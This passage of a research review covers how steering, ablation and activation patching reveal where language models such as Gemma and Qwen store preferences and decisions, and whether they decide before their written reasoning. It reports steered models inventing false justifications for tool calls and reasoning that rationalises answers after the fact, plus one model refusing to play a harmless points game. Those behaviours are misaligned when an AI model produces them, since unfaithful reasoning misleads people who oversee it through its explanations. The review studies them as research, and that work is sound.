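The figure of 0.530 combines very different results. Each conflict was run in both directions, making eight combinations. In six of them, more than 65% of genuine answers followed the system prompt, while in the other two almost none did. The check also made mistakes, such as accepting a future-tense answer as present tense. The steering results come from one model and four conflicts about format and style, so they don't show how conflicts over more important instructions would respond to steering.

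### Telling the causes apart

One possible cause of these failures is that the probe relies partly on features that merely correlate with the choice. Adding these features to the state may have no effect or an unwanted one. The comparison along one family of directions best supports this explanation because it changed only the direction.

A direction can also be readable in a layer that is too late for steering. In the experiments of Sadeghi and Becker, probes at 75% to 88% of the network's depth still ranked true answers above false ones about 94% to 96% of the time. But at 88%, steering with the difference in means had only 2% of its peak effect on Llama, 6% on Gemma and 23% on Qwen. Steering for sentiment kept much more of its effect at these depths. One likely reason is that they measured sentiment in the next word, and steering a late layer at the last token can change that word's logits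 directly. Steering applied to the tokens of a task lacks this direct effect on the output.

Another possibility is that Qwen represents how much it favours a task redundantly, along many directions. Changing one of them may then have little effect because the others still determine its choice. This would explain why small pushes have a weak effect, but a large enough push along one direction should eventually outweigh the others.

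Large pushes are also a problem because they take the activations outside their usual range. Qwen refused in 12% to 20% of steered trials, three to four times as often as Gemma. This could be because steering disrupted Qwen, or because Qwen refuses more often even without steering.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because the same fraction of a state's length can be a strong push in one model and a weak one in another. Sadeghi and Becker needed pushes of about 10% of the state's length on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, but only 1% on Gemma-3-12B, to produce a similar side effect. If the larger models differ in the same way, the 5% pushes that were ample for Gemma may have been far too weak for Qwen. Gilg and colleagues tried stronger pushes only at layer 38, not at earlier layers.

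Activation patching could distinguish between these causes. Researchers would choose tasks with equal numbers of tokens, then replace the full state over one task with the state from a prompt that had a much less attractive task in the same position. Repeating this at every layer would show up to which layer Qwen's choice depends on the task tokens, without assuming anything about directions. If patching stops changing the choice before the middle of the network, then most of the layers in the pilot were too late.

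At a layer where replacing the full state does change the choice, researchers could then try narrower changes and see which of them restores the effect:

| Change that restores the effect | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|
| A stronger push along the preference vector | The original push was too weak |
| A push along the difference in means | The probe relied on correlated features |
| A push along several preference directions at once | Redundancy |
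| Setting the projection to a value that occurs with well-liked tasks | Activations outside their usual range |
| The same push, with each token kept at its original experts | Routing |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared adding a direction with setting the projection on it to a fixed value. At matched strengths, the two methods worked almost equally well on Llama, with peaks of 0.530 and 0.522. Setting the projection mainly helped by keeping the text coherent at extreme strengths. On Qwen, every test in the table would need random directions as a control and far more than 10 pairs. If replacing the full state changed the choice and none of the narrower changes did, Qwen's choice would probably depend on something in the task tokens that these linear directions don't capture.

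## Removing and transplanting the signal

Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma-3-27B's choices almost completely by steering with the preference vector, but this didn't show whether the model normally relies on that vector. Researchers test this by removing an internal state, or replacing it with one from another prompt, and checking whether the choice changes.

Removal means ablating a direction $v$, which turns a token's state $h$ into

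$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v .$$

If researchers remove the signal over both tasks in a prompt, the direction no longer distinguishes one task from the other. The size of this change depends on the model's own state, whereas in steering the researchers choose it, so we can learn more from removal about how the model normally works.

Researchers have to remove a direction while the model runs to test whether the model uses it, because a probe can depend on a direction that the model ignores. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) removed three directions out of 4,096 from a medical language model's activations, and a classifier's accuracy on those activations fell from 51.4% to 25.8%. The drop disappeared when the directions came from one half of the data and the classifier was tested on the other half. Adding the same directions to the running model did not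 reliably change its behaviour.

Transplantation, or activation patching, replaces a model's internal state with one that the model itself produced in another run. Researchers don't need to find the right direction first.

### Removing the preference vector

Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from every token's state, at one or more layers, while Gemma chose between tasks. For each pair of tasks, they compared the majority choice over three runs with the majority choice without any removal. The two agreed in about 98% to 99% of pairs at every layer tested, including layer 23, where steering worked best. As a control, they removed five random directions in the same way, which disturbed the choices more, lowering agreement to between 75% and 97%.

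Agreement of 98% or 99% is close to the highest possible. If Gemma picks the poem over the equation in 90% of runs, the majority choices from two separate sets of three runs will agree only about 95% of the time, even if nothing has changed. Removing the preference vector therefore changed the majority choice in very few pairs beyond those that might have changed by chance.

But majority choices are a coarse measure. If the preference vector supplied half of the logit gap in every pair, removing it would halve each gap without reversing any. In a pair with a gap of 4.2, the model's chance of picking its preferred task would fall from 98.5% to 89%, and the majority of three runs would still favour that task about 97% of the time. The result is therefore much better evidence against a dominant role for the vector than against a moderate one. Comparing the logit gaps before and after removal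 would be a more sensitive test.

Removing the signal at a single layer also lets later layers rebuild it from the rest of the state. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) avoids this by removing the capitulation direction at three points in every layer, so that no part of the network can write to it.

The same formula can have a large effect on other behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used it to remove one direction at every layer of a model whose answers sometimes derailed. The number of derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers, but 19 derailed in the first test and 23 in the second. One would expect this pattern if a model relies on a direction, and Gemma showed the opposite.

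### How much can one direction matter?

Gilg and colleagues offer two readings of this result. The one they find simplest is that the choice depends on many directions, so the model can work without this one, while removing a random direction may disturb some of the others. The weaker reading is that removing any one of the 5,376 directions is too small a change to matter.

Removal might have much less effect than steering because it erases a smaller difference between the two tasks than steering creates. Steering pushed the tasks apart by 12% of the average state's length, 6% in each direction. Without steering, each task's projection would be about 1.4% of that length ($1/\sqrt{5376}$) if the length were spread evenly over all dimensions. Two independent projections of that size typically differ by about 1.9%, roughly a sixth of the difference that steering created.

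The steering results also give an estimate of how much the natural difference contributes to a choice. Steering at full strength gave odds of about 99 to 1, a logit gap of 4.6. If the gap grows in proportion to the difference along the direction, a natural difference of 1.9% contributes about 0.7. That would raise a task's chance of being chosen from 50% to 68%, but it wouldn't overturn a clear preference. The true contribution may be larger, because steering also reversed choices in which Gemma strongly favoured one task. Still, a direction that controls nearly every choice under steering could contribute only modestly without it.

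The arithmetic doesn't explain why removing a random direction changed up to a quarter of the choices, which shows that a single direction isn't always too small to matter. The preferred reading also has difficulty explaining this result. A random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.014 with any direction the model uses to choose, so removing it should change the projection on that direction by only about 1.4% of its usual size. Removing the preference vector should have a larger effect, because it presumably overlaps more with the directions that matter.

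Evidence from other models also suggests that removing a random direction should be nearly harmless. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured how much removing a direction reduces the separation between examples with and without a concept. Removing the concept's own direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average. Removing a random direction reduced it by about the share expected by chance, which is one divided by the number of dimensions, or about 0.02% if the same held for Gemma.

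It is also puzzling that steering with a random direction at 6% had no measured effect on which task Gemma picked, while removing about 1.4% did. This may be partly because the two experiments measured different things. The steering experiment measured how often Gemma picked the steered task, which would not change if a random push reversed equally many choices towards and away from that task. The removal experiment measured agreement with the baseline, which falls when choices reverse in either direction.

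Another possible explanation is that a few numbers in the state are much larger than the rest. Suppose one number accounts for 99% of the state's squared length, so that all the others together have only 10% of its length. Removing a random direction still changes the state by about 1.4% of its length, but the change is spread over all the numbers. It therefore equals about 14% of the length of everything except the large number, which might well disturb a choice. If the large number also varied a lot between tasks, the preference vector would give it little weight, because fitting the probe divides each weight by the standard deviation of its number. Removing the preference vector would then avoid most of this disturbance. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how much of the state each removal takes away, and by choosing random directions that take away as much as the preference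 vector does.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* uses another negative control besides a random direction, which is a direction fitted in the same way as the direction it studies but that had failed an earlier test. To test for redundancy on Gemma, researchers could remove several directions that predict preferences at once and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of unrelated directions.

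### Transplanting the end of the turn

In their patching experiment, Gilg and colleagues looked for the model's choice at the token that closes the user's turn. Suppose a prompt offers a poem as Task A and an equation as Task B, and the model answers "A". A second prompt, the donor, lists the same tasks in the opposite order, and the model answers "B" because the poem is now Task B. The researchers save the model's state at the closing token of the donor prompt, then run the original prompt again and insert the saved state at the same token. If the model now answers "B", it has followed the donor's answer, even though Task B in the original prompt is the equation.

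They used 100 tasks from across the range of utilities and tested all 4,950 pairs five times in each order. When they replaced the state at every layer, Gemma's choice flipped in 56.9% of 9,611 orderings. They also replaced the line break after the closing token, although in a pilot the line break carried no signal on its own.

They then replaced the state one layer at a time, using 932 orderings per layer. The flip rate was near zero up to layer 24, rose over layers 25 to 27, stayed above half from layers 28 to 34, and dropped to near zero at layer 35.

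A patch can fail if it is applied at too early or too late a layer. At layer 24, the closing token doesn't yet seem to hold the choice, and later layers can still compute it from the tasks in the original prompt. At layer 35, changing the closing token no longer affects the answer because the relevant information has already passed to the tokens that follow, even though probes can still read preferences from the closing token at layer 59. Results from the layers in between don't show exactly when this transfer happens.

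With a flip rate of 56.9%, many choices stay the same. Some of these may come from pairs where Gemma answers with the same letter in both orders, since the donor would then carry the letter the model would have chosen anyway. The tokens after the closing token can also take information directly from the tasks, so the model's answer may not depend on the closing token alone.

The stored choice seems to lie mostly outside the preference vector. At layer 32, replacing the closing token's whole state flipped more than half of the choices, while removing the preference vector from every token changed only 1% or 2%. A possible explanation is that the closing token stores something like "the second task", which a direction for how good a task is would not represent. Transplanting only the component along the preference vector could test whether the choice lies mostly outside it.

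### Does the token store a slot or a task?

The donor's state might encode which slot to pick, which task to pick, or both. Gilg and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities using 200 orderings. The ordinary patch flipped about 84% of choices in this set, so these orderings were easier to flip than average. When they renamed the options in the original prompt from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2", the rate was still about 75%, so the stored signal can't be just the answer's letter. When they replaced both tasks in the original prompt with unrelated ones, the rate fell to about 31%.

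They interpret the 31% as a positional component, meaning "pick whatever is in this slot", because it works even with tasks that the donor prompt never contained. They attribute the other 53 percentage points to a task-identity component, which affects the choice only if the donor's preferred task is available. In their account, the flip is reliable when the original tasks are present because both components then lead to the same choice.

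The positional component is well supported, but the argument for task identity doesn't fit the design. In the example, the donor's state might contain both "slot B" and "the poem". The poem is in slot A in the original prompt, so a signal for the poem should make the model keep its answer, and only a signal for slot B would flip it. The two signals therefore conflict when the model prefers the same task in both orders. A stored task could cause a flip only if the model answers with the same letter in both orders, and a stored slot would then have no effect.

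Much of the drop to 31% could have a simpler explanation. With two unrelated tasks, the model will often already favour the slot that the donor encodes, so there is no choice to flip. If this happened half the time and the experiment didn't exclude such cases, a purely positional signal that worked 84% of the time would flip about 42% of choices. The remaining gap between 42% and 31% could mean that the signal for a slot depends partly on the tasks in it.

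A test with three options would be clearer. Suppose the original prompt lists a poem, a tax form and an equation, in that order, and the model picks the poem. The donor prompt lists the equation second and includes a statement that the model hates poetry, so the model picks the equation. If the patched signal encodes the chosen slot, the model would then pick the tax form, which is second in the original prompt. If the signal encodes the chosen task, the model would pick the equation. If the patch has no effect, the model would still pick the poem.

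### From value to answer

Steering and patching together suggest a tentative sequence in Gemma. Between layers 17 and 26, the tokens of each task carry information about how favourable the task is, and changing it there changes the choice. From about layer 25, the result of the comparison builds up at the token that closes the user's turn. The choice stays there through layers 28 to 34, and the model uses it at later tokens to produce an answer. The ranges fit together well, because steering the task tokens stops affecting the choice just as replacing the closing token starts to affect it.

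The evidence for the early part of the sequence is weaker than for the rest. Steering on the task tokens can determine the choice, but removing the preference vector had little effect, even at layer 23. Gemma may compare tasks along other directions, or compute their value only when it compares them. Patching the task tokens, the same test that could explain the failure on Qwen, would help settle this.

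Studies of multiple-choice questions have found similar final steps. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied three small models from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families. The questions came from a general knowledge test, a test of completing descriptions of everyday events, and a simple task in which the prompt states the answer and the model only has to find its letter. The researchers moved the correct answer to a different slot, saved the last token's state, and inserted it into a run with the original order.

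In Olmo, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, the patch began to determine the answer at layer 24. The same layer mattered for easy and hard questions. The effect came from the attention block, mainly from one of its 32 attention heads, the units that bring in information from other tokens.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also multiplied the state after each layer by the matrix that normally produces the final logits, to see which answer would score highest if the model stopped at that layer. The correct letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, so the answer was determined a few layers before it appeared in the logits. In each layer, only one to four heads contributed noticeably to any answer letter.

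The researchers suggest that layer 24 encodes the slot of the answer and layer 29 encodes the label in that slot. When they kept the answer in the same slot but changed the labels from letters to numbers, the patch took effect at layer 29 instead of layer 24. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo gave some probability to A, B, C and D in earlier layers, then switched to the correct labels at layer 29. These results agree with the renaming test on Gemma, where the signal at the end of the turn mostly survived a change of labels.

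The two experiments patched different token positions. Olmo's answer comes directly from the last token, so a patch there still works in the final layers. Gemma's closing token comes before the tokens that produce the answer, so patching it in late layers has no effect. Olmo's answer also became settled about 75% of the way through the network, while Gemma's storage layers were roughly 45% to 55% of the way through.

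Gemma might therefore use the same general mechanism to answer "which task do you want to do?" as for "which answer is correct?". If so, we learn little about preference in particular from finding the stored choice. The computation specific to preference would happen earlier, when the model determines which option to choose. Removal gives the least support for the preference vector's role in that step.

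### Pain and pleasure in a points game

Researchers have applied the same methods to a game in which the prompt attaches pain or pleasure to one of the options. The game comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). The model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to get as many points as possible. In one version, picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", and in another, picking 2 also brings pleasure. The prompt gives the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight phrases, which range from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain and to "exhilarating" for pleasure.

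The game adapts experiments in which animals trade one need against another, such as staying somewhere colder to get better food. Without pain or pleasure, each of the nine models picked option 3 in all 50 runs. Four of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Cohere's Command R+) made at least one clear trade-off, meaning that most responses switched away from option 3 once the pain or pleasure was strong enough. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra point of pain cut the odds of picking option 3 by 94%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, but pleasure had little effect on their choices.

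Some results suggest that training or wording affected the choices more than intensity did. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play when the prompt promised intense pleasure, and in one refusal it mentioned addictive behaviour. Command R+ traded points against increasing pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure should motivate a choice. They leave open whether these representations motivate the model itself or only help it imitate people, and suggest that examining models' internal workings could help answer this.

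Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, attempted this with Gemma-2-9B, an older and smaller model than the one in the preference experiments. The model reliably picked 3 when the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure. When 3 brought pain, it picked 2 in about 99% of valid responses. When 2 brought pleasure, it picked 2 in 98% of responses if the prompt gave the intensity as a number, but only once in 400 runs if the prompt used a phrase. The choice depended heavily on the format and hardly at all on the amount of pain, so this model is poorly suited to studying how intensity affects a decision.

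A linear probe on the last token separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly at layers 0 and 1. This is weak evidence that the model represents value, because one group of prompts contains the word "pain" and the other contains "pleasure". Bianco and Shiller also fitted and scored each probe on the same prompts. The game has only 36 versions with pain or pleasure, and a probe with thousands of weights can nearly always separate so few examples.

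They compared this with a baseline that only counts words and pairs of words. The baseline scored 0.259, or 0.741 with the labels reversed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that word counts explain a substantial part of the signal but not all of it. However, counting the word "pain" should separate the prompts perfectly, so a score below 1 suggests a problem with the baseline. It doesn't show that the model's activations contain something beyond the words.

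When the prompt gave intensity as a number, probes at the last token explained 64% to 83% of the variance in intensity, depending on the layer and which part of the layer they read. These probes weren't tested on held-out data either. They show that the model represents the number in the prompt, but it may not use that number when it chooses.

Interventions give more direct evidence. Bianco and Shiller subtracted the average state for pain from the average state for pleasure and steered with the resulting direction. They measured the logit for "2" minus the logit for "3", which was 1.25 without steering. At layer 15, adding 200 units of the direction raised this margin to 2.19, and subtracting 200 lowered it to −0.31. The probability of "2" ranged from 42% to 90%, counting only those two answers. Steering by small amounts had almost no effect, and at layer 13 the effect was reversed. Steering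 the output of layer 14's attention block had the largest effect, with probabilities from 28% to 96%.

These shifts are modest for such large pushes. A push along the direction that separates the logits of "2" and "3" changed the margin by about 50 to 59 points at the same site. This shows that the method works, but it doesn't replace steering with random directions, which the study doesn't report. The starting margin is also surprisingly small, giving "2" a 78% chance against "3", although the model had picked 2 almost every time in the pain version. The interventions may therefore have tested a weaker form of the choice than the model showed in its behaviour.

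Removing the pain–pleasure direction at layer 15 lowered the margin from 1.25 to 1.125. Replacing the whole state with the average for pain or for pleasure didn't change the margin. At layer 14, replacing the output of all 16 attention heads with the averages for pleasure or pain produced a difference of 0.188 between the two conditions. Replacing only head 2 or only head 3 produced a difference of 0.063, but replacing heads 1 to 3 together produced none.

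Bianco and Shiller interpret this as a signal spread over several heads, with some redundancy. The effects may be too small to support any explanation. Nearly all the reported margins are multiples of 1/16, which suggests they are rounded, and 0.063 is a single rounding step. Bianco and Shiller acknowledge that several of these estimates come from small prompt sets and have no measure of uncertainty.

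They also examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. Layers 14 and 15, which they describe as late, are less than 40% of the way through the network. In the larger Gemma, replacing the end of the user's turn had no effect at a similar depth, and in Olmo, the answer at the last token settled only after three quarters of the layers. Replacing the last token's state at layer 15 may have had no effect because that state didn't yet contain the choice. Repeating the experiment on the other 26 layers, with prompts that differ only in whether they mention pain or pleasure, would test this directly.

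## Is the choice made before the written reasoning?

When Gemma chose between two tasks, the token at the end of the user's turn already stored the choice, but Gemma answered almost immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer or act. This text could be the process that leads to the choice, or, if the residual stream already holds the choice when the writing starts, a justification of it.

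The studies on this question looked at decisions, such as whether to call a tool or which answer to give, rather than likes and dislikes. A model might explain why it picked a poem over an equation in the same way, but none of these experiments tested that.

The model processes the prompt in a single pass through its layers before it writes anything. Each word it then writes becomes input for the next, so the text can carry intermediate results that the first pass didn't produce. If a probe can predict the eventual choice from the model's state before the first word, the choice is decodable early, but this doesn't show that the model has committed to it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) places commitment at the point where the model's own preference among the possible answers becomes stable. A choice can be decodable well before that. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic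 Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that early decodability doesn't imply that the model would give that answer at that point, or that later computation wouldn't change it.

### Whether to call a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that models decide before they write their reasoning. The paper studies two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The requests came with descriptions of tools, which are programs the model can call, and the model had to call a tool or respond without one.

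Logistic regression probes were trained to predict whether the model would call a tool. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a random case in which the model calls a tool scores above a random case in which it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Just before the first word of reasoning, the AUC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. It dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning could still change a fair number of decisions.

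The researchers then steered the models with the difference between the two groups' mean early states. They report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows how many decisions flipped at the strongest setting when the models reasoned first, with each figure based on 100 examples.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls that steering prevented | Tool calls that steering caused |
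|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the direction. But this effect doesn't show that the early state fixes the decision. The researchers added the steering vector while the model read the prompt and throughout its reasoning, so it could have changed the decision at any point. With reasoning switched off, the same strength flipped only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions. If the decision were complete before the reasoning began, one wouldn't expect reasoning to make it so much easier to change.

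When steering flipped the decision, the written reasoning often justified the new one. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it treated the volume control as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. They classified 53 of these as inventing facts, values or intentions to support the call, and the other five as acknowledging an obstacle but dismissing it with a weak argument.

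This doesn't show that the decision came before the argument. If no available tool fits the request, any reasoning that ends in a tool call has to contain a bad reason for it, whether the reason produced the call or the other way round. The reasoning was also less smooth when steering prevented tool calls. On BFCL, the judges agreed on 39 of GLM's flips of this kind, and in 24 of them the text went back and forth between the two actions. In some other cases, steering made the reasoning much longer without changing the decision.

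### Which answer to give

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models write out reasoning when asked, but haven't had the reinforcement learning that teaches reasoning models to deliberate. The tested models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from clues about an ordering, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

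Cox and colleagues built the probe from a difference in means at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They randomised which letter stood for "yes" so the probe couldn't rely on a preference for one letter. For each model and task, they also took 50 correct answers and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or edited it to imply the opposite answer. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

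| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Answers that changed without the reasoning | Answers that changed after misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The anachronism results show most clearly that an answer can be decoded before the written reasoning and still change. The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach it, but misleading reasoning still changed most of the answers.

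Cox and colleagues say the probes are weaker on logical deduction because the models compute these answers during the reasoning, which helped accuracy most on this task. It raised Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90% correct. That is probably part of the explanation, but removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the logical deduction answers the researchers tested. The models could often work out the answer while processing the words "So the best answer is:", even though the probe couldn't reliably read it just before them. A weak probe therefore isn't enough to show that the written reasoning produced the answer.

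Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers in all five models, and did so more often than steering with random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. This comparison is needed because the random vectors also flipped answers. Their effect levelled off at about 50%, the rate expected if a model were guessing on yes-or-no questions. The gap between the two kinds of steering was widest in the larger models, mostly because random vectors affected them less.

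When the steered answer was wrong, the reasoning sometimes supported it with a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were correct but didn't support the conclusion. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that statement implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that the second pattern shows that something besides the written reasoning influences the answer. They also acknowledge that they kept steering while the model wrote the answer itself, so the steering may have pushed it towards "yes" or "no" at that point. In a random sample of 200 classified cases, 108 fit neither pattern. They had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which looks more like damaged reasoning than an attempt to justify a fixed answer.

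The results differed on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The AUC before the reasoning was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering changed the answers no more than the random directions did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write because their training rewards reasoning that leads to good answers.

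### Whether to speak or stay silent

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found almost no sign that the model decided before reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B the start of a conversation between several people and asked whether an assistant should speak now, for example to correct an error, or stay silent. The model reasoned first and then output one of two symbols.

Before the reasoning, probes for the decision reached an AUC of 0.664. A classifier that used only word statistics from the conversation reached 0.631, and the uncertainty on each figure was larger than the gap between them. At the end of the reasoning, the probes reached 0.976. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to answer without reasoning. Probes on that version reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text alone. A high score was expected there because the next token was the decision,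 but it shows that the probes could detect a decision when one was present.

Mendi and Bent also measured the AUC 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning. It stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, so they conclude that the decision forms late. The low AUC at the start is good evidence against an early decision on this task, but the measurements in the middle are less informative because they come from single tokens at arbitrary points in the text, where the model's state may mainly serve to predict the next word. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on single tokens performed near chance throughout the reasoning of much larger models, while a probe that pooled information from all the tokens so far could predict the answer. The limits of single-token probes might also explain why the AUC dipped early in the reasoning about tool calls.

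The high reading at the end is also hard to interpret, because a model that has just written "so I should stay silent" has put its decision into the text. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) shows how strongly upcoming words can affect a probe. On a synthetic puzzle, Qwen3.5-4B discussed several candidate answers before choosing one. Just before it named a wrong candidate, a probe could predict that name 97% of the time. A probe trained on the same states to predict the final answer was right only 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. Its accuracy was also at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote the answer in its conclusion, but reached 86% one token before. A probe that succeeds late in the reasoning may therefore be detecting words the model is about to write or has just written.

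Mendi and Bent used another probe to predict which of five kinds of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. The probe was right about half the time before the reasoning and less often afterwards. Qwen3-8B seems to represent the kind of situation it is in before it represents how to respond.

### How much the prompt gives away

A decision, like a preference, can be predicted from a description of the situation alone. Suppose half the requests in a benchmark come with a suitable tool, and the model calls a tool in 95% of those cases and 5% of the others. A probe that detects only whether a suitable tool is present would predict the model's decision with an AUC of 0.95, even if the model had not yet begun to decide.

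The tool-calling experiments are open to this objection. Some When2Call prompts come with no tools, so the model cannot call one. The BFCL test combined two sets of requests, one that the available tools fit and one that they don't, so a probe could score well by detecting which set a request came from. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no baseline from the text alone. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that, before the model wrote anything, probes could detect whether a request needed a tool, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The signal was present even when the model failed to act on it, and these probes were about as accurate as those for the decision itself. The yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. A sentence about a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima is anachronistic whatever the model answers, and Cox and colleagues think that their probes recover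 general concepts such as plausibility, which then determine the answer.

*Why2Speak* addresses this directly with a text baseline, but word statistics describe a conversation poorly, and a stronger encoder might have closed the small gap that remained. Mendi and Bent also compared conversations only with others of the same kind, because most of their cases for speaking came from specially written scenarios and many of the cases for silence came from ordinary dialogue. Probes on the mixed set overstated how much of the decision was present early. They chose each probe's layer without using the test data and checked the results against shuffled labels.

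Cases in which the model's choice differs from the correct one also help show which of the two a probe detects. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains separate probes for whether a tool is needed and whether the model calls one. Han and colleagues looked at 102 general-knowledge questions that Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly. Their probe, which read the whole text so far, gave the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. A probe that only detected which option was true would have given the correct answer far more often than the wrong one.

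Repeated sampling can test this without a probe. Each time a model is given the same prompt, its state before the first word of reasoning is the same. If it calls a tool in six runs out of ten, that state can't have settled the decision, and the difference must come from the random choice of words afterwards. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With reasoning on and no further instructions, 17 of 20 sampled answers said to walk, so the initial state favoured walking but didn't guarantee it.

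A model can make the same choice every time without having made it before the written reasoning. For example, a model that multiplies 48 by 76 in writing might get 3,648 every time without having computed that number beforehand. To show that a consistent choice was made before the reasoning, researchers would need to cut off the reasoning or copy the model's internal state from before it into another run.

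### Task, training and control

The studies probably disagree largely because their tasks differ. Boppana and colleagues compared easy and hard questions on the same models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On the general knowledge exam MMLU, their probes could predict the final answer from near the start of the reasoning, long before another language model could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Spotting an iPhone in 1945 is more like an MMLU question, while working out an ordering from clues, or weighing whether a conversation needs a correction, takes more steps.

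Comparisons within a single model suggest that the answer depends on the task. On GPT-OSS-20B, Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict tool calls accurately before the reasoning began, while Cox and colleagues could predict most yes-or-no answers only weakly. On Qwen3-8B, Mendi and Bent found little sign of an early decision to speak, but Han and colleagues could read answers to exam questions before the model had mentioned any of the options. The studies also used different probes, so the task may not explain all of the difference.

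Whether a model was trained to reason explains less. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B are both reasoning models, yet they had readable early signals and responded to steering. GPT-OSS-20B resisted steering, possibly because of its mixture-of-experts architecture. That architecture is why Esakkiraja and colleagues didn't try to steer it. What a model practises does seem to matter in one respect, because the fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B that answered at once did worse when it had to reason first.

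The controls account for some of the remaining disagreement. The study with the strictest controls found the least evidence of an early decision, and nobody knows how far the AUC for tool calls would fall under the same controls. Even with the controls, Mendi and Bent found a modest signal beyond the text baseline before the reasoning when they used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, and they limit their conclusion accordingly.

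### Written reasoning as evidence of why a model chose

A fluent explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice. In the steering experiments, researchers changed the models' decisions by adding a vector, but the models gave reasons that referred only to the request. A person reading the Baby Shark reply would conclude that the model had misunderstood what the tool does. That misunderstanding might have been a real step toward the tool call, but the added vector caused it, and nothing in the reply hinted at that.

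The written reasoning can still change the choice. Misleading reasoning overturned most of the models' answers about anachronisms, even though those answers could be read almost perfectly in advance. Mendi and Bent measured the effect of the content more carefully. When they cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of Qwen3-8B's decisions changed. When they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. The cut alone would overstate how much the model depends on its reasoning, because much of the disruption came from breaking the format: without reasoning, this model speaks in almost every case. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is a better estimate of what half of the actual reasoning contributed.

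How much we should trust the written reasoning therefore depends on the kind of choice. On a hard problem that the model can't solve in one pass, the written steps probably help produce the answer, so reading them is informative. A choice between a poem and an equation may be closer to the easy questions, because Gemma can make it without writing anything. If a model says it chose the poem because it was the shorter task, a better test than reading more of its reasoning is to make the poem longer and see whether the model still chooses it.
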